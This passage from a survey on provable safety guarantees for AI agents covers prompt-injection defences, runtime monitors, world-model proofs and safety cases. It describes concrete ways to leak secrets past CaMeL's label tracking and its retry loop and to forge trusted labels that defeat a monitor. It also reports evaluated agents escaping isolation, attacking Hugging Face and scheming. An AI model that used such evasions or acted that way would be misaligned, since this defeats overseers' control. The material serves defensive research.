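- A call with real consequences needs a trusted origin, which may include its arguments.
- Data may go to a channel only if everyone who receives it there may read it.

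Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that along any given sequence of actions, changing the secret data cannot change the public data those actions write. The theorem does not cover what an observer learns from which actions the agent chose, so it would not rule out the lunch invitation. Nor does it cover clues such as timing, and it treats the model as deterministic. They chose this weaker property because one that also covered the choice of actions would rule out nearly all public actions after the agent had used secret data.

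### How many tasks remain possible

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks with planted attacks. The "basic" agent in this table reads everything directly. All four rows show the share of tasks that agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
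| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks provided the security, and hiding untrusted data let the agent complete more tasks with the checks on in every area except travel. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

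*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks, performance was comparable only with the policy checks off. Using GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of attempts without checks and 37.5% with them. Both figures are imprecise because there are only 16 banking tasks. TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through a programming language's type system, also did worse with checks on, completing 8 of 21 Slack tasks instead of 15. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

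Some of the lost tasks conflict with the policy itself. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in an untrusted file, the payment details must come from that file. Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, lets the planning model *endorse* such data, marking it as trusted for a purpose before the agent reads it. Randori completed 75% of attempts with GPT-5.2, although it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Removing endorsement lowered completion from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

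In two of 1,296 attacked runs, the attack succeeded against Randori. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment requested in a file, and the attacker had replaced the request. The agent had endorsed the file, so the label check allowed the payment.

### Stronger theorems and their limits

Randori runs on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof of a stronger property than explicit secrecy. If a program uses no endorsement, changing the secret data cannot change the probability of any publicly visible result. The one exception is that an observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the interpreter's language, including those a model writes during the run.

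CaMeL had no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found ways to leak information without CaMeL tracking it. In one example, a program starts with two public variables, *rich* and *helper*, both set to true. If the user's balance is above a threshold, the program sets *helper* to false. If *helper* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. When the balance is high, the instruction that changes *rich* never runs, so CaMeL never labels *rich* as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is above the threshold. The program can then e-mail an outsider whenever *rich* is true.

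Another gap was outside the tracked program, in the loop that CaMeL uses to retry failed plans. The loop carries no labels, and each attempt can reveal one bit by showing whether a policy blocked it. With enough retries, an attacker could recover the whole secret. Randori instead tests its plan on artificial data and uses the real files only when the plan works.

Guarantees for single agents can also fail when the agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several CaMeL agents, one of which delegated tasks to the others. Text from a database reached the delegating agent as untrusted data. When that agent put the text into a request, the next agent treated it as a trusted instruction from its user. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. None succeeded when the agents also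 sent untrusted data through a separate channel.

Because CaMeL writes its plan in advance, a program can check the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through it. It can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer without prior approval, and return the offending path so that the model can repair the plan. It can also check that every path closes the incident ticket, which a monitor that only blocks calls cannot guarantee. The ticketing tool could still fail when the agent uses it.

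### Formal rules on recorded attacks

A monitor can enforce its rule perfectly and still miss many attacks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules in temporal logic and replayed recorded runs through a monitor. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, turning off protections, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or system. The rule for deletion is

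$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall a\,\big(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some earlier point".

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%). They also flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a collection of attacks made up of chains of calls that each look harmless on their own. Of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, they flagged 36 (29.3%).

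Kekatos and colleagues do not report precision, the share of alarms that are real, and precision depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of the office agent's 10,000 monthly runs were successful attacks and these rates applied, the rules would flag about 70 of them and 2,900 harmless runs, so about 2.4% of the alarms would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

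These errors arose mainly because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, since the user says nothing after the first instruction. A rule against unapproved payments therefore flagged every payment. In recordings from τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before changing a booking or order, 52.5% of runs contained the user's permission before the change. The logic did not cause the errors, as four monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks.

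A more specific rule did better. When the monitor flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data, alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. All these figures come from replays, so they do not show how an agent would behave after a monitor blocked it.

### Wrong labels and missing vocabulary

The office agent's proof still depends on files being labelled correctly at the start. If 1 run in 10,000 sends out a file that someone forgot to label, the organisation has about one leak a month. To support the limit of 1 leak in a million runs, the developer needs evidence that such mistakes are at least a hundred times rarer. Checking 3,000 outgoing files and finding every label correct would only support an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of wrongly labelled files.

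Attackers may also be able to create labels. Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that made the attacker look like a known recipient. This defeated the specific rule for payments in 94% of the runs it had flagged, and a similar rule for e-mail in 99%. The attack stopped working when the monitor trusted only answers to lookups the agent had made. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still succeed.

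A monitor also cannot block a harm that its rules do not cover. The 136 STAC attacks that the rules missed ended in actions outside the five categories, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. Adding categories for such actions would catch similar attacks, but some harms depend on what a text means. In R-Judge, a collection that includes unsafe advice and misinformation, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

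### Permitted actions with bad effects

An action can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. Costa and colleagues note that a planted e-mail could make the isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent would send to the right person. The office agent could likewise quote a customer the wrong price while using only public files and staying within its e-mail limit.

The policy also does not check whether the model had a good reason to act. In one FIDES run, the task was to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The model changed it because one payment was large, without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, because the model had seen only trusted data. A cap limits the total damage from such decisions, but somebody has to set it at a level the organisation can tolerate.

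### Faults in the monitor and ways around it

Even a monitor that has been proved correct depends on software and hardware outside the proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what its specification requires. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, that the processor behaved as documented, and that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code had no errors. It also assumed that no device could overwrite the kernel's memory directly. The developers later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, where it no longer relies on the compiler being correct.

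An agent's monitor needs a similar list, including the code that translates tool calls into the terms of the policy. Kekatos and colleagues' translation code treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but those letters also appear in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this mistake and a related one raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. A proof that the monitor evaluates its formulas correctly would not have revealed either mistake.

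The premise that every action passes through the monitor can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. A proof that relied on the agents' isolation would have falsely assumed that they could not reach outside companies or one another.

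The office agent's developer therefore needs separate evidence that the agent is isolated. The developer can list every route data could take out of the agent's environment, including web requests, shared folders and error reports, and have testers try each one from inside. Network logs that the agent cannot alter can reveal traffic that bypassed the monitor. The developer must repeat the tests after each configuration change, since a single mistake can open a new route, as it did in Anthropic's supposedly sealed test environments.

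## Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

A monitor can stop the office agent from e-mailing a labelled file because the e-mail must pass through the organisation's own software. Other harms occur outside that software. Suppose the organisation runs a clinic, and the agent also orders a medicine that patients need every day. A monitor can cap the agent's spending, but the clinic may still run out of the medicine if the supplier is slow or more patients come than usual. To prove that the clinic will not run out, the developer needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.

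The description can be simple. Suppose every order arrives within seven days, nobody can cancel an order, the clinic uses at most 40 packs a day, and it starts with 320 packs. Each morning, after the agent has placed its orders, a small program orders more if needed to bring the total in stock and on order to at least 320 packs. Everything on order on a Monday morning will have arrived by the following Monday morning. From the first Monday to the end of the second, the clinic uses at most 8 × 40 = 320 packs, so it has enough. The same argument works from any starting day, so the proof holds for any length of time, whatever the agent orders. It no longer applies if one delivery takes nine days or a broken refrigerator spoils the stock.

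### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose arguments of this kind as a general approach to making powerful AI systems safe. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
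- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

For the clinic, the world model consists of the limits on delivery time and demand. The specification is that the medicine never runs out, and the evidence is the calculation with 320 packs. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its internal workings. But the definition requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, so the clinic's model should have included the refrigerator.

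Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data. |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
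| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The clinic's model would be roughly at level 3 if supply-chain experts had checked it. One system can combine levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with. The model can allow a set of behaviours rather than predict what those people will do, but the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each behaviour in the set. For example, the limit of 40 packs a day covers every pattern of demand up to 40.

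Specifications have eight levels, from none to a complete account of everything people might want. The clinic's rule is at level 3, a hand-written condition for a limited property. Guarantees also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that a violation cannot happen in the model, and the next strongest is a proof that its probability is below a stated limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that would converge on a valid limit with enough computing power. Such an estimate may still be too low when the developer has to use it, so it cannot yet be relied on as an upper bound.

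### What has been built since

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build such systems through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would use machine learning to help experts build the models, and a third would apply the results.

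ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In late 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, explaining in a November interview that many of the capabilities it had meant to fund seemed likely to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that £18 million moved from machine learning to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

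ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes will not go ahead, although existing projects will continue. In one of these, which resembles the clinic example, a team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with companies to test applications. The page lists no finished system with a guarantee about physical effects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

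The shift to cybersecurity makes the modelling easier, because a program's code describes its behaviour far more exactly than any model describes a supplier's. But it leaves the harder part of the original proposal largely undemonstrated. Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* (January 2026) reports that Dalrymple told The Guardian the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, though he thought controlling and limiting the damage might still be possible.

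### ProbGuard: a model learned from recorded runs

Developers can also learn a model from data. ProbGuard, the monitor that made a simulated household agent safer, uses a model of the agent and its surroundings together. Wang and colleagues build and use the model as follows:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
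2. The expert rules out impossible states and impossible moves between states. A car that has crashed, for example, cannot go on to reach its destination.
3. A program converts recorded runs into sequences of states and counts the moves between them.
4. It converts the counts into probabilities. If $n_i$ recorded moves start in state $i$, $n_{ij}$ of them lead to state $j$, and $k_i$ moves from $i$ are possible, the estimate is $(n_{ij}+1)/(n_i+k_i)$.
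5. From these probabilities, it calculates the chance of staying safe from each state.
6. During a run, the monitor looks up the chance for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

The extra 1 in step 4 keeps the program from treating a move as impossible just because nobody recorded it. If none of 184 moves from a state led to a fire, and four moves are possible, the estimated chance of a fire is 1/188, or 0.5%.

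To see how the monitor can warn in advance, suppose that an agent at the stove finishes cooking safely with probability 0.8 and walks away with the stove on with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. If $u$ is the risk while it is at the stove and $v$ the risk while it is away, then

$$u = 0.2v, \qquad v = 0.3 + 0.7u.$$

The solution is $u$ = 7% and $v$ = 35%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would do nothing while the agent is cooking but would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen.

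Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. In all seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, the monitor gave a warning beforehand. With a threshold of 30%, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with less than a second's lead in three scenarios, and there were no false alarms in a small set of safe scenarios. With a threshold of 70%, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but there were false alarms in all the safe scenarios. Detecting every violation at that setting is not an achievement, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would do the same.

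The statistical guarantee concerns how far the learned model's answer can be from the truth. If $p$ is the true chance of staying safe and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate, then with enough recorded runs

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so with 95% confidence the estimate is accurate to within 10 percentage points. They calculate that this requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs, but their guarantee is weaker because it assumes that moves missing from the recordings cannot happen. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or scenario. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not apply to the results, though the results do show that the monitor can be useful.

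Even with enough runs, an error of 10 percentage points is far too large for the office agent's limit of 1 in a million. The formula behind the driving figures requires about 5 million runs for $\varepsilon$ = 1 in a million, even if none of them is unsafe. The zero-failure rule requires only 3 million runs for the same limit, so learning a model saves no testing in this case.

The guarantee also does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states, and collecting more runs does not reduce them. For example, hot oil is more dangerous than hot water, but the monitor gives both the same risk if no fact in the model distinguishes them. The monitor may also miss a danger that depends on what happened earlier in the run, because the model predicts the future from the current state alone.

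### A bound from the most dangerous plausible theory

ProbGuard relies on a single model, whereas *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers many theories of the world at once. It illustrates the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The committee's highest estimate of an action's danger cannot be too low, because one of the estimates is correct. A majority vote on whether the action is dangerous could be wrong, because the person with the correct theory may be in the minority. The calculation can also take into account how well each theory fits the data.

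Let $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the probability of theory $\tau$ after the data $D$, and let $h_\tau(x)$ be the probability, according to that theory, that action $x$ causes harm. Bengio and colleagues select the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product

$$P(\tau \mid D)\, h_\tau(x).$$

This theory is dangerous but still plausible. Their theorem states that, once there is enough data, the harm probability under the true theory $\tau^*$ satisfies

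$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x).$$

A guardrail can therefore block any action for which the right-hand side is too high. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero.
- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.
- The theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two of them make identical predictions about the data.

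Under these conditions, the true theory $\tau^*$ eventually becomes the most probable one and remains so. From then on, $\tilde\tau$ is no more probable than $\tau^*$. Because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product of probability and predicted harm, it must predict at least as much harm as $\tau^*$.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and with less, the bound can be badly wrong. Suppose the clinic considers buying a month's medicine from one supplier. The chance of a shortage is 0.1% if the supplier is sound and 50% if it is close to bankruptcy. When the data leave a 1% probability that it is close to bankruptcy, multiplying each theory's probability by its chance of a shortage gives 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% for the sound theory and 1% × 50% = 0.5% for the bankruptcy theory. The guardrail selects the bankruptcy theory and reports a limit of 50%. When the probability of the bankruptcy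 theory falls to 0.1%, the products are about 0.1% and 0.05%, so the guardrail selects the sound theory and reports a limit of 0.1%. If the supplier is in fact close to bankruptcy, this limit is 500 times too low.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for this case, but these hold only with some probability. A standard result about Bayesian updating shows how such a bound can work. If the true theory starts with probability $w$, the chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is always among those with a probability of at least $\delta w$, and the highest harm estimate among them is a valid limit. With $w$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the clinic has to consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.05%.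 The bankruptcy theory, at 0.1%, still counts, and the limit is 50%. The developer has to assume the value of $w$, since nobody knows which theory is true.

This caution makes the guardrail block many harmless actions. When the probability of bankruptcy is 1%, the average risk of a shortage is about 0.6%, but the limit is 50%. The problem is worse for the office agent, which needs the risk of each action to stay below 5 in a billion. To achieve that, a guardrail that uses the product rule would have to block an action whenever a theory with a probability above 5 in a billion predicts that the action is certain to cause harm. Ruling out every such theory would take an enormous amount of data.

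The evidence so far comes from simulations. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes them as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly, and reports results consistent with the theory. In realistic settings, a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities of the theories and find the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action. Bengio expects the approximation to improve with more computing power but lists the network's errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

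### When the model may be wrong

The clinic's proof assumes that deliveries take at most seven days, ProbGuard's guarantee assumes a good choice of states, and the Bayesian bound assumes that the true theory is on the list. Let $R$ be the event that the assumptions behind a proof hold for the whole period it covers. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid R)\,P(R) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R) \le P(\text{harm} \mid R) + P(\text{not } R).$$

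The total risk is at most the risk if the model is right plus the probability that the model is wrong. If a developer proves a risk of 1 in a million and is 99% confident in the model, the total is at most 0.0001% + 1%, or about 1%. Improving the proof to 1 in a billion would barely change this limit, whereas raising confidence in the model to 99.9% would cut it to about 0.1%. To support a limit of 1 in a million, the developer would need, for example, to prove a risk of 1 in 2 million and be 99.99995% confident in the model.

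How the doubt grows over time depends on what might be wrong. Suppose the 1% is the chance that the developer has misunderstood how the mail server forwards messages. Then either every run is affected or none is. Over a month of 10,000 runs, the proved risk adds up to at most 1% and the doubt is still 1%, so the chance of any leak is at most 2%. But some errors can occur anew at any step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A proof that the system is safe in the model then shows only that it is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this bound is practically zero for the office agent's two million steps a month.

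The inequality assumes that harm is certain if the model is wrong. A backup can lower the bound if it still works in that case. If it prevents 99% of the harm that would otherwise occur when the model is wrong, the 1% chance that the model is wrong contributes only 0.01%, and the total is about 1 in 10,000. As with other backup controls, the 99% has to hold in the cases where the model fails, not just overall.

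### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's authors, answers several objections from Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that a proof can apply only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. For example, engineers had a guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander's software but no proof about the physical landing. He argues that a strong guarantee would also need detailed data about the initial state of everything relevant. He believes a developer would have to simulate an entire human body at the molecular level to show that a DNA sequence is harmless. He expects any guarantees to cover only short periods.

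The reply accepts that every model differs from the world, but argues that a model can be useful without being exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact value. To screen a virus, the reply suggests modelling how each of its proteins interacts with the proteins on a human cell's surface, to check whether any could help the virus enter the cell. A sequence that passed could not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the author concedes that building the wider screening system based on it is too hard for current technology.

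A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious policy if they differ. Switching this way allows short guarantees to protect a system for a long time. The verifier only has to show that, after the next few steps, a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. If it cannot, the backup takes over. The clinic could let the agent try unusual ordering plans as long as an emergency supplier could still deliver before the stock ran out.

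The reply works where a cautious limit is enough. The clinic only needs to know that a delivery takes at most seven days, not exactly when it will arrive. If seven days is hard to defend, the clinic can assume 14 and keep 600 packs in stock or on order instead of 320. This costs more, but the assumption is much safer.

Dickson's objection holds where nobody can set a useful limit. The virus check covers infection, but a DNA sequence could also code for a toxin. The effects of an e-mail depend on what its reader believes and does, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction would include harmful ones. The reply largely agrees. It describes the approach as poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

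Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a weak answer to Dickson, because an agent can cause harm by accident without an accurate model of anything, and people may not be able to audit a model that an AI system uses internally. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) supports learning models that a verifier can analyse, but reports that current methods need an accurate model in advance, need full knowledge of how the environment works, or do not scale to large problems. In one of Delgrange's examples, a delivery robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the route is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there.

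### Has the proposal only moved the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a different criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification as one approach among several, but he says of the proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince others that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the effort on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

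Dalrymple and colleagues had already responded to this kind of criticism. They argued that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, including the belief that future use will resemble a test. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so others can examine them.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof does not supply confidence in the model, which often has to come from ordinary testing. Suppose the clinic's supplier has made 3,000 deliveries, all within seven days. If future deliveries resemble past ones, the zero-failure rule implies that the chance of a delivery being late is at most 0.1%. For a year of daily deliveries, the union bound then implies that the chance of at least one late delivery is at most 36.5%. Even with the proof that the clinic never runs out, we can therefore conclude only that the chance of a shortage that year is at most 36.5%.

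But moving the problem helps if the new problem is easier. The delivery limit concerns one supplier, and the clinic already has records to check it against. Unlike test runs of the agent, the limit remains useful when the developer replaces the AI model. The clinic can also spot a late delivery before the medicine runs out, which gives it time to use another supplier. Threat modelling would probably have identified slow deliveries as a danger, but someone would still have had to calculate how many packs to keep.

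## Judging whether a claimed guarantee is meaningful

The clinic had a proof that its medicine would not run out, yet the evidence behind the proof supported only a 36.5% limit on the chance of a shortage in a year. Someone who saw only the word "proof" would have expected much more. Anyone who has to judge such a claim can look for gaps of this kind by asking six questions:

1. Which harm does the claim cover, under what conditions and for how long?
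2. Does it give a number, or rule the harm out completely?
3. What does it assume, and what evidence supports each assumption?
4. Can someone outside the developer check it?
5. Is the limit low enough for what is at stake?
6. Which changes would end it?

A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true, but nobody should rely on it as an upper bound. Recent documents about advanced AI contain examples of each kind of failure.

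### How real documents fail

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published outline of an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The outline includes the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". As worded, the claim has no time limit or conditions of use, and it doesn't define "novel". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more precise about harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An observer could recognise such an event, although a thousand separate incidents costing $1 million each would not meet the threshold.

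The framework is much vaguer about probability. OpenAI requires further safeguards before deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding, but its section on accepting residual risk gives no maximum acceptable probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is no more specific when he writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", in an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

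Percentages can mislead too. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that reduced *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a risk reduction measured in tests. Even if the rate were the same in real use, just under 1% would mean almost 100 cases of scheming in 10,000 runs.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, since replaced, illustrates the question about assumptions. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. In the same policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving persuasion out if there were evidence that its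 risk was below some stated percentage. A lack of understanding doesn't justify leaving it out, and it contradicts the assumption that the list of threats is complete.

Outside checking has improved but is still limited. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions, but readers won't be able to check the missing evidence.

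Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first of these depends heavily on the second, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

OpenAI's rule for responding to alerts shows why a limit has to suit the stakes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour. An hour may be fast enough to stop a slow theft of data but far too slow to stop the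 deletion of a database. The hour begins only when the monitoring system detects something, so the rule sets no limit on harm the system misses.

Finally, a promise can end for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A customer who relies on those requirements would have to watch OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI.

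### The safety case

Most claims about a whole system need several kinds of evidence. Engineers assemble this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries, including aviation and carmaking, have since adopted it.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and a good one also records doubts. For the office agent, one claim might be that no file labelled confidential can leave the organisation. The argument is that all outgoing traffic passes through the monitor and that the monitor blocks labelled files. The evidence is a proof about the monitor, network logs, and the results of attempts to bypass the monitor. The doubts include routes the testers did not think of.

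The argument matters because it shows why the evidence supports the claim. A record of 3,000 clean runs supports a claim about next month only if there is a reason to expect similar runs next month. Feakins and colleagues object that the outline about cyberattacks places evidence directly under its claim, without an argument connecting them. Many safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, where each goal leads down to smaller goals and finally to evidence, so a reviewer can quickly spot a goal with nothing beneath it.

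The diagram does not establish how much risk is too much. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for using the method on the most capable models, equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. The developer and the people affected still have to say what risk they would not accept.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. They mainly object that most proposed cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aviation, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The criticism is especially strong for rare harms, because a test of practical size cannot rule them out.

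They would begin the case before training and continue it until the developer retires the system. The developer would log each hazard and what it did in response. A named *risk owner* would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In one of their examples, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. Its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, then adds a second kind of training because the first is imperfect.

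This gives others a record to examine, but the example does not measure how much risk remains after the second kind of training. The sample case also supports the claim that a system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" by examining only two hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive behaviour by the model. Feakins and colleagues present it as an illustration, but a real case would need a reason to believe that no other hazard could be catastrophic. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy lacked such a reason.

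Deciding what the case should cover can also be hard. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system and then specify the environment in which it must be safe. If the boundary is too tight, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers become responsible for things they cannot control. They also usually focus on harm from intended use rather than from attacks. The office agent fits this practice badly because its developer controls the monitor but not the organisation's forwarding rules, and because hostile e-mail is part of the agent's ordinary environment.

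### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on a frontier model. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

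Training needs its own safety case because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. They do not cover use inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A case under the guidelines covers the training itself, the isolation of the model and the monitoring of its actions. An article on a Chinese financial news site by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge it:

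- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
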